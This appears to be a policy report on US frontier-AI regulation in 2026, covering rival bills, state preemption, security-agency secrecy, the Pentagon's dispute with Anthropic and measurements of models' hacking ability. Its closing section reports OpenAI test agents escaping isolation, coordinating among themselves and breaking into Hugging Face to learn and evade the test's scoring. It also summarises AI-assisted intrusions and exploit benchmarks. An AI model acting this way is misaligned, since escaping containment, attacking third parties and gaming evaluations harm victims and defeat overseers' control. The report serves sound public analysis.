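| Agency in charge | Commerce; in the July text, no other agency could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce, through CAISI | Commerce | Commerce |
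| State law | July text blocks new state rules on the same subjects; revision allows stronger ones | Allows stronger rules | Allows stronger rules | Overrides some state laws |

The choice between a licence and a blocking power matters most when the regulator is slow. The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until someone approves it, so a backlog delays products, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model unless the secretary stops it, so a backlog might let a dangerous one through. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That fairly describes how the administration treats the biggest companies, but a law would also apply to firms that now have little reason to cooperate.

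Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would require government evaluators to test models before a company used them internally and before it released them, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This partly answers Bessent's call for liability, because a victim would presumably not have to show that the developer intended the attack.

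The draft would also let CAISI regulate how models are developed, as well as judge finished ones. CAISI could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop a model, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Sacks and others worried about China would have most reason to oppose this provision because, unlike a short test before release, it could slow American research.

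The security agencies would lose the lead under these proposals, but they could still contribute. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow classified testing and help from other agencies' experts. The July FRONTIER Act would make the secretary's order the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could probably still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as foreign access. They could also ask a company to wait, since a request isn't legally a restriction, so the bill would limit informal pressure less than its wording suggests.

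Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give the security agencies a larger part in writing the standards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a common scale of AI hazards and publish it within six months. Each level would require its own safeguards, much as laboratories that handle more dangerous germs must take more precautions. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, an arrangement modelled on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Writing the scale jointly would draw on the NSA's knowledge of hacking without leaving it to decide alone which models are dangerous.

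Some of this could start without a new law. On 13 October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration asking for standards, testing sites and outside evaluators. Existing agencies could begin work on all three, but they would still depend on developers' consent.

### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. A company spokesperson said it reflected proposals Anthropic had been making to lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft has the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

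The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary restrict a model and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would first have to persuade a court, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A company might fairly want a judge involved before officials shut down a product worth billions. But the evidence of an imminent attack may be classified or incomplete, and if the developer publishes the model's weights during the court case, they cannot be recalled.

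The evaluators would also have weaker supervision. They would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That rule would prevent the most obvious kind of bribery, but it wouldn't stop a company from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. This is plausible if the court procedure replaced powers the government already has, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. A milder form of the same criticism applies to the July FRONTIER Act, which would also make one procedure exclusive but would let officials act much faster. Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not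 precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### State laws

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors had frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois in mind. States would have kept their general laws, rules for the people who use AI, and protections for children.

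Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, wanted one set of rules instead of fifty, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A company that sells the same model everywhere can reasonably want this. But preempting state law would also stop states from acting if the federal regulator did little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, described the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft, as the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

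The revised FRONTIER Act and the other two congressional bills instead set a federal minimum that states can exceed. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It could leave California with considerable influence over national policy. On 18 November the state released proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing during and after training, emergency shutdowns, and limits on recursive self-improvement. If California adopted them, developers based there would have to meet them whatever the federal minimum was. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements its existing frontier law to affect AI governance in other states and countries.

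Allowing stronger state laws also gives companies less reason to support a bill, because preemption was one of the main things Congress could offer them in return for accepting regulation.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Chilson counted six frontier releases in three months in spring 2026, and at that rate companies would release another 36 models before then. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat quicker. Its regulator would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. The SAFE AI Act partly makes up for its delay by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once. The secretary might use them to stop a plainly dangerous model, but would have to recognise the danger without the new testing system.

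The danger could be difficult to recognise. Bureau of AI objects that the SAFE outline's phrase "serious and immediate danger" leaves officials to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. The FRONTIER Act's casualty and damage thresholds are clearer, but officials would still have to predict whether a model would cause that much harm. A model's measured ability to break into test networks is only part of the evidence they would need.

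Starting sooner would also mean relying on worse tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this objection to a similar federal framework that OpenAI had proposed. It said that severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist", so a law can't simply list them as duties. The objection is less serious when testing for hacking than when testing for deception or loss of control, where a model might behave differently during a test.

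The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, sees the bill's approach as a way around this problem. The bill puts few technical details in the law and lets verifiers propose their own methods, which the regulator can stop accepting when they go out of date. This also helps with Cairncross's worry that detailed rules quickly become obsolete. The SAFE AI Act would be harder to carry out, because the government itself would have to set safety standards and know how to test them.

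It would also need many more people. CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year. Ten evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the September accord would cost $18 million, excluding computers, at an illustrative $300,000 per evaluator. Without a much larger budget, the government's evaluators could not do the job the draft gives them.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for private verifiers because expertise is scarce. The best independent evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small organisations that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Licensing would give them steady customers and a right to examine models, and the article predicts that investment and talent would follow. This would probably increase the amount of testing, but it is less clear that customers would pay for research into better tests if existing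 ones satisfied the regulator.

Letting very large developers choose and pay their own verifiers also creates a risk of capture. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to prevent a repeat by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the market remained independent.

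These safeguards are better than those in Anthropic's draft, but the threat of losing a licence is a weak deterrent when disasters are rare. A lenient verifier could approve risky models for years before one of them caused enough harm to expose the leniency. Having the government test models, as in the SAFE draft, removes the commercial pressure, but evaluators may still go easy on companies they hope to work for later.

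The sponsors respond to concerns about costs for small companies by saying that the heaviest duties apply only to firms that spend heavily on AI. Obernolte's office says that smaller innovators can build new technologies "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". The tiers largely support this, because a company needs an audit only if it spends at least $1 billion. But the bill counts the original training run along with later changes to a model, so a start-up that retrained a very large open-weight model might have to publish risk reports and report incidents. Those duties are modest, though the regulator would need to make clear which start-ups they covered.

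### Where the bills stand

None of the bills had become law by early December. The House sent H.R. 9925 to its energy and science committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Trahan and four others, making six sponsors, three from each party. Obernolte had not formally joined the November revision, though Trahan said the two were still talking. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and Maloy was the only Republican backing any of the three current proposals.

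Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the bill would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) said a bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, probably the same one, was far from a deal.

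The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The House majority is enough to bring a bill to a vote, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

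## The case against giving security agencies the lead

Some critics of the security agencies want strict rules for frontier AI but don't want those agencies to run them. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported in August. Critics like Trahan accept that a model such as Mythos can be dangerous, but they worry that once officials treat AI mainly as a security matter, those officials will make decisions in private that the public, the courts and the companies can't easily challenge.

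### Securitization theory

Political scientists call this shift securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which studies what happens when a leader calls something a threat to survival, whether or not it is one.

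In ordinary politics, a government that wants to restrict a product has to give reasons, hear from opponents and win a vote or survive a lawsuit. A leader who says that the country's survival is at stake is asking to skip some of those steps. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, stresses that this works only if the public, legislators or others affected accept the claim and tolerate the unusual response.

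The paper predicts that abstract dangers are easier to securitize than familiar uses of AI. People who use a chatbot at work can compare an official's warning with their own experience, but they can't do that with a system they have never seen. Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and the classified networks fits this prediction, since hardly anyone outside government could check it. But the paper argues from theory and doesn't test the prediction, and Mythos fits it only partly, because software makers could confirm for themselves that the flaws Mythos found in their products were real.

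Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed official AI documents from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They linked terms that appeared within 15 words of each other and ranked each term by how strongly it was connected to other well-connected terms. In the American documents, the top five were education, employment, finance, justice and health. The top European terms were mostly about certification procedures, and the Chinese ones about generated content and its labelling. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use words like "safety" to mean quite different things.

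The study assumes, without testing it, that all three governments have securitized AI. Counting neighbouring words can't show whether an audience accepted a threat or whether a government broke its normal rules. The documents also predate the events of 2026, but they are still a useful record of what American officials wrote about before hacking became their main concern.

Buzan and colleagues generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because emergency measures are hard to contest. Officials can't use their theory to judge whether a particular threat is serious enough to justify such measures, but they can use it to separate two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a model is dangerous, and whether the danger is a reason to give up published rules and appeals. Governments regulate aircraft and medicines in public, for example, even though both can kill many people.

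### Secrecy

Secret rules are hard to correct. If officials clear a model and criminals later use it to shut down a hospital, the threshold may have been too high, the tests may have missed something, or officials may have seen the test results and cleared the model anyway. People outside the process can't tell which of these to fix because they can't see the classified threshold or the unpublished August framework.

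After the White House meeting in August, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Forlini. McGuire studies emerging technology and competition with China, so the objection isn't confined to people who distrust security agencies.

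A classified test also creates practical problems for small developers. Under Biden's order, a start-up could check its planned training run against the published threshold of 10²⁶ operations before spending any money. With a classified test of hacking ability, it can't find out whether the rules cover its model until it has built most of it, and a 30-day review then adds another month of salaries before any sales. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Those companies can ask what an unclear term means, while competitors that weren't invited have to guess.

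Officials do have good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. If the tests were public, developers might train their models to pass them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA finds hardest to stop. The burden on small companies is also limited, because few train frontier models and the review is voluntary.

But this defence justifies only part of what the administration has withheld. It could publish its definitions, its deadlines, and the number of models it reviews and delays each year without helping anyone cheat. Congress's intelligence committees are a real check because they can examine classified material, but a member who finds a problem can't simply tell voters about it. The government's handling of software flaws shows how little the public can learn under a similar arrangement.

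### Conflict of interest and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The NSA is supposed to help contain powerful hacking models, but it also wants them for its own spying. The US government has dealt with a smaller version of this conflict of interest for years through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, its procedure for deciding whether to report a newly found software flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for spying.

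The White House published the charter for the process in November 2017. An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including the Pentagon and the CIA but also the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security. The NSA provides the secretariat. Board members consider how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how much damage an attacker could do with it. They weigh this against the intelligence the government would lose by reporting the flaw. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy, and the board is supposed to reconsider each undisclosed flaw every year.

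The public evidence on how this works is thin. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Twenty-nine were new submissions, and the other ten were reconsidered cases from earlier years, which the government had presumably kept secret at first. It didn't know how many of the 39 flaws the manufacturers had since repaired.

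The government has not published how many flaws it kept in 2023. If the board considered 45 flaws that year, the 39 disclosed were 87% of the total, but if it considered 390, they were only 10%. The intelligence committees receive fuller figures in a classified report, which must also include the number of flaws that agencies exempted from review, according to Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The law requires public appendices going back to 2018, but by early 2025 the government had released only the one for 2023.

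The NSA has a mixed record on disclosing security flaws. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit in April 2017. A month later, criminals or spies used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. But in January 2020, the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, which the agency could have exploited. The agency also gave up some secrecy to help defenders when it issued a public warning about encryption in December 2026.

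So the agency doesn't always put spying first, and giving civilian departments a say probably helps. But outsiders have had to trust that the balance is right, and the WannaCry case shows that the public suffers when the government keeps a flaw secret and then loses control of it.

Frontier models make the problem harder in two ways. A project like Glasswing turns up thousands of flaws, too many for a board of senior officials to discuss one by one. The process also covers only flaws, not models, so if the NSA wants to delay a model's release, no board with civilian members votes on whether the reason is defence or espionage.

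Defenders of the NSA reply that people who break into computers are the best judges of a tool for doing so. That is largely true, and a civilian agency would need years to build up the same skills. This expertise supports having the NSA design and run tests, but it is a weaker reason to let the agency decide how to act on the results, because that is where its conflict of interest matters.

### Harms that security agencies don't handle

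Critics fear that if security officials lead on AI, problems like discrimination, lost jobs and consumer fraud will get less attention. The NSA has no reason, for example, to study the harm to a person who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring program. Employment, finance, justice and health were among the most central terms in the American documents Guo and Zhang studied, but the NSA's benchmark covers none of them.

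The timing doesn't fit the simplest version of this objection. Trump repealed Biden's order more than a year before Mythos, so deregulation had already removed many federal commitments on civil rights and workers before the security agencies took a leading role. The civilian FRONTIER Act is also narrow and would leave biased hiring to other laws.

A division of labour also has some merit. Courts can still apply anti-discrimination law to an employer that uses AI, and no one would benefit from giving that job to the NSA. On this view, a narrow security rule is good because it keeps exceptional powers away from everyday uses of AI.

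The objection is more convincing as a claim about attention and money. Congress passes few technology laws, and CAISI is small, so time and staff spent on hacking tests cannot go to other work. To show that this has happened, critics would need evidence such as falling budgets or fewer investigations into AI discrimination since spring 2026, not just a shift in what officials talk about.

A security agency's list of harms is especially likely to omit those the agency itself might cause. Mass surveillance of Americans, for example, was one of the two uses of AI at issue in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

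### Coercion and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details what went wrong. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude.

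In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

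On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

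Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memorandum justified the designation, messaged Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

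The Pentagon more often gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of links to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth applied the label under two laws at once, and each law sends challenges to a different court.

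In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the newspapers, and Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Lin also noted that the government was by then discussing work with the company on Mythos, which made little sense if officials thought Anthropic might sabotage them.

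On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law Hegseth used doesn't require bad intentions, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't access a model the military is already using, but it trains each new version, and the Pentagon would eventually have to replace the old one. Katsas also took seriously an episode in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. This made Michael doubt that the software would keep working.

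| | California ruling, 27 August | Washington ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | A 2010 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it doesn't work |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
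| Failure to give advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless, if it was an error at all |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

The courts could reach opposite results on the designations because the laws define the risk differently. They disagree more directly about the government's motive. The majority's explanation is plausible for keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems, since a customer may well drop a supplier that refuses its terms. But a worry about military operations is no reason to stop the housing finance regulator from using Claude or to forbid a contractor from using it for unrelated work. Lin blocked both of those wider bans, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and the September ruling did not change that part of the decision.

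Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or become an official security threat.

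On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

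Civil-liberties groups mostly saw the case as a threat to free speech. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and 149 former judges. It lists one outside brief for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

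Thayer (2026) makes the best reply to the coercion objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he thinks that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Two of the appeals judges had a related concern at the May hearing, where Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A commander can't easily plan around software that might refuse an order. Still, the Pentagon could have removed that uncertainty by ending the contract, as Amodei had offered. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

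The dispute was about what the government buys, and the security agencies' role in releasing models raises different legal questions. But the dispute still matters for regulation because some of the same people are involved. Michael, for example, is now building the task force's early-warning system for breaches. A company with something embarrassing to report has reason to wonder what he would do with the information if the company later fell out with the Pentagon.

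It also makes honest security decisions harder to recognise. The June export controls on Anthropic's newest models came while both lawsuits were under way. There is no public evidence that the controls were retaliation. Forlini reports that officials then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before the models returned, and OpenAI was asked to limit its own launch the same month. But officials had given Anthropic good reason to suspect their motives and had published no standard it could use to check them.

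Moving the decision to a civilian agency would not solve this by itself. The civilian Commerce Department issued the June directive. Anthropic won in California because a judge could make the government produce its reasons and compare them with what officials had written at the time. A developer facing a classified threshold would find it much harder to get that kind of review.

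## How dangerous are frontier models' hacking abilities?

How much control is reasonable depends partly on how much damage a frontier model could do. If a model can take over a well-defended bank overnight, even secret rules might be justified to keep it from criminals. If it only speeds up what skilled hackers already do, better defences may be enough, as David Sacks argues. Since April 2026, developers and government testers have published many measurements of models' hacking ability, and AI agents have broken into several real organisations.

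### The steps of an attack

A typical break-in has four steps. An attacker finds a flaw in software the target uses, then writes an exploit for it. The exploit often gives them control of only one unimportant machine, so they move through the network, collecting passwords and using further flaws, until they reach something valuable. Then they copy the data, or lock it and demand a ransom. They also have to avoid detection throughout.

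Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, describes finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote that they were most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and combine those parts into a complete attack. For example, a flaw that reveals a little of a computer's memory may be harmless alone but serious when combined with two others.

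### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its main results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) on the day it announced the model. The company had given an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos produced 181 working exploits. An attacker would normally also have to get past the browser's other defences, which Mythos did in a separate case by combining four flaws in a browser.

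They also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause, from a simple crash (tier 1) to complete control of the program (tier 5). Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 once and went no higher. Mythos reached tier 5 on ten targets, all of them fully patched. The search had roughly 7,000 starting points, so these successes were rare, but an attacker may need only one and can repeat the search for as long as they can afford it.

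The searches were fairly cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash the machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. They don't say how often this failed, and engineers at an AI company aren't typical novices.

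Outsiders couldn't check most of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details secret. It published digital fingerprints of some findings so that people can later confirm it had them at the time. Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. This is good evidence that the flaws were real, but it doesn't show how many an attacker could use. Mythos failed to produce a working exploit for one serious flaw in software that keeps cloud customers apart.

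### Simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell models, has tested more of the steps together. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos solved 73% of its expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The table combines results from several rounds of testing, and a dash means AISI gave no figure.

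| Model | Average steps completed | Full takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models as of July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The two versions of Mythos caused some confusion. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* was right about the early version, which took over one simulated network as often as GPT-5.5 did. But Project Glasswing members had the later version, which did better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

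A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between three and six successes might be luck. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it includes partial progress, and it rose from 16 to 28.5 in about half a year.

The bigger limitation is that these networks have no staff watching for intruders and little security software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is still worrying for a local clinic or a small supplier, but it is much weaker evidence for claims about classified military systems, such as the one Senator Warner relayed in June.

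AISI also tracks how quickly models are improving. It estimates how long each of its puzzles would take a human expert, then works out the longest puzzles a model can solve 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing less than threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But only six of the puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how good the best models are.

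### Whether Mythos was a real jump

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the trend was right, models would probably have reached Mythos's level by around November 2026. Seven months matters a lot to someone repairing a hospital's computers, but the trend suggests that Mythos brought the problem forward rather than created it.

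The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in 21 organisations' software was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not be due to Mythos's abilities alone, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to people looking for flaws. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

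The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly searched its code with several AI tools before Mythos examined it. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Curl is one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world, so this result doesn't show how Mythos would do on neglected software.

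Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and identified more accurately which flaws matter. This can still help attackers or defenders a great deal if they spend most of their time checking reported flaws.

### Models released since

Later results show that the ability is spreading but still has limits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to let anyone download it. Kimi K3 gained full control with none of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. But it took over The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before that spring, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

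The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 226 challenges involving real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. These challenges are closer to a real attack than a simulation is, and they include the hard job of finding a way in.

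Astra solved none of the challenges in Irregular's top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra was also barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. These results are the best recent reasons to doubt that models can quietly take over a well-run network.

These reasons aren't very strong, though. The top category had only seven challenges, and a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each would still fail all seven about a fifth of the time. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also relays a separate OpenAI assessment, in which Astra took less than 12 hours to build a working exploit against the hardened core of an operating system. That exploit would help someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it.

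### Attacks by people using AI

The evidence that criminals and spies are using these models is weaker than the evidence from tests. In June the heads of the American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies said that "adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively", but the passage quoted in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* gives no examples.

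The best-known case predates Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. The AI's reports sometimes included supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic had unusually good evidence because the group used its product, but it also had an interest in how the story came across.

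This case shows that attackers can save a lot of labour without the newest model, but not how much more harm they would do with Mythos. Outsiders will find that hard to measure, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company didn't know which model had powered the agents and believed the break-in was a deliberate attack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and that nobody had told them to break in.

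### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking part in an OpenAI test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep each one isolated. It unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks, with flaws that nobody could exploit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, got around the isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

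The agents broke into a real company mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to METR. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had got them and were looking for a way around that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

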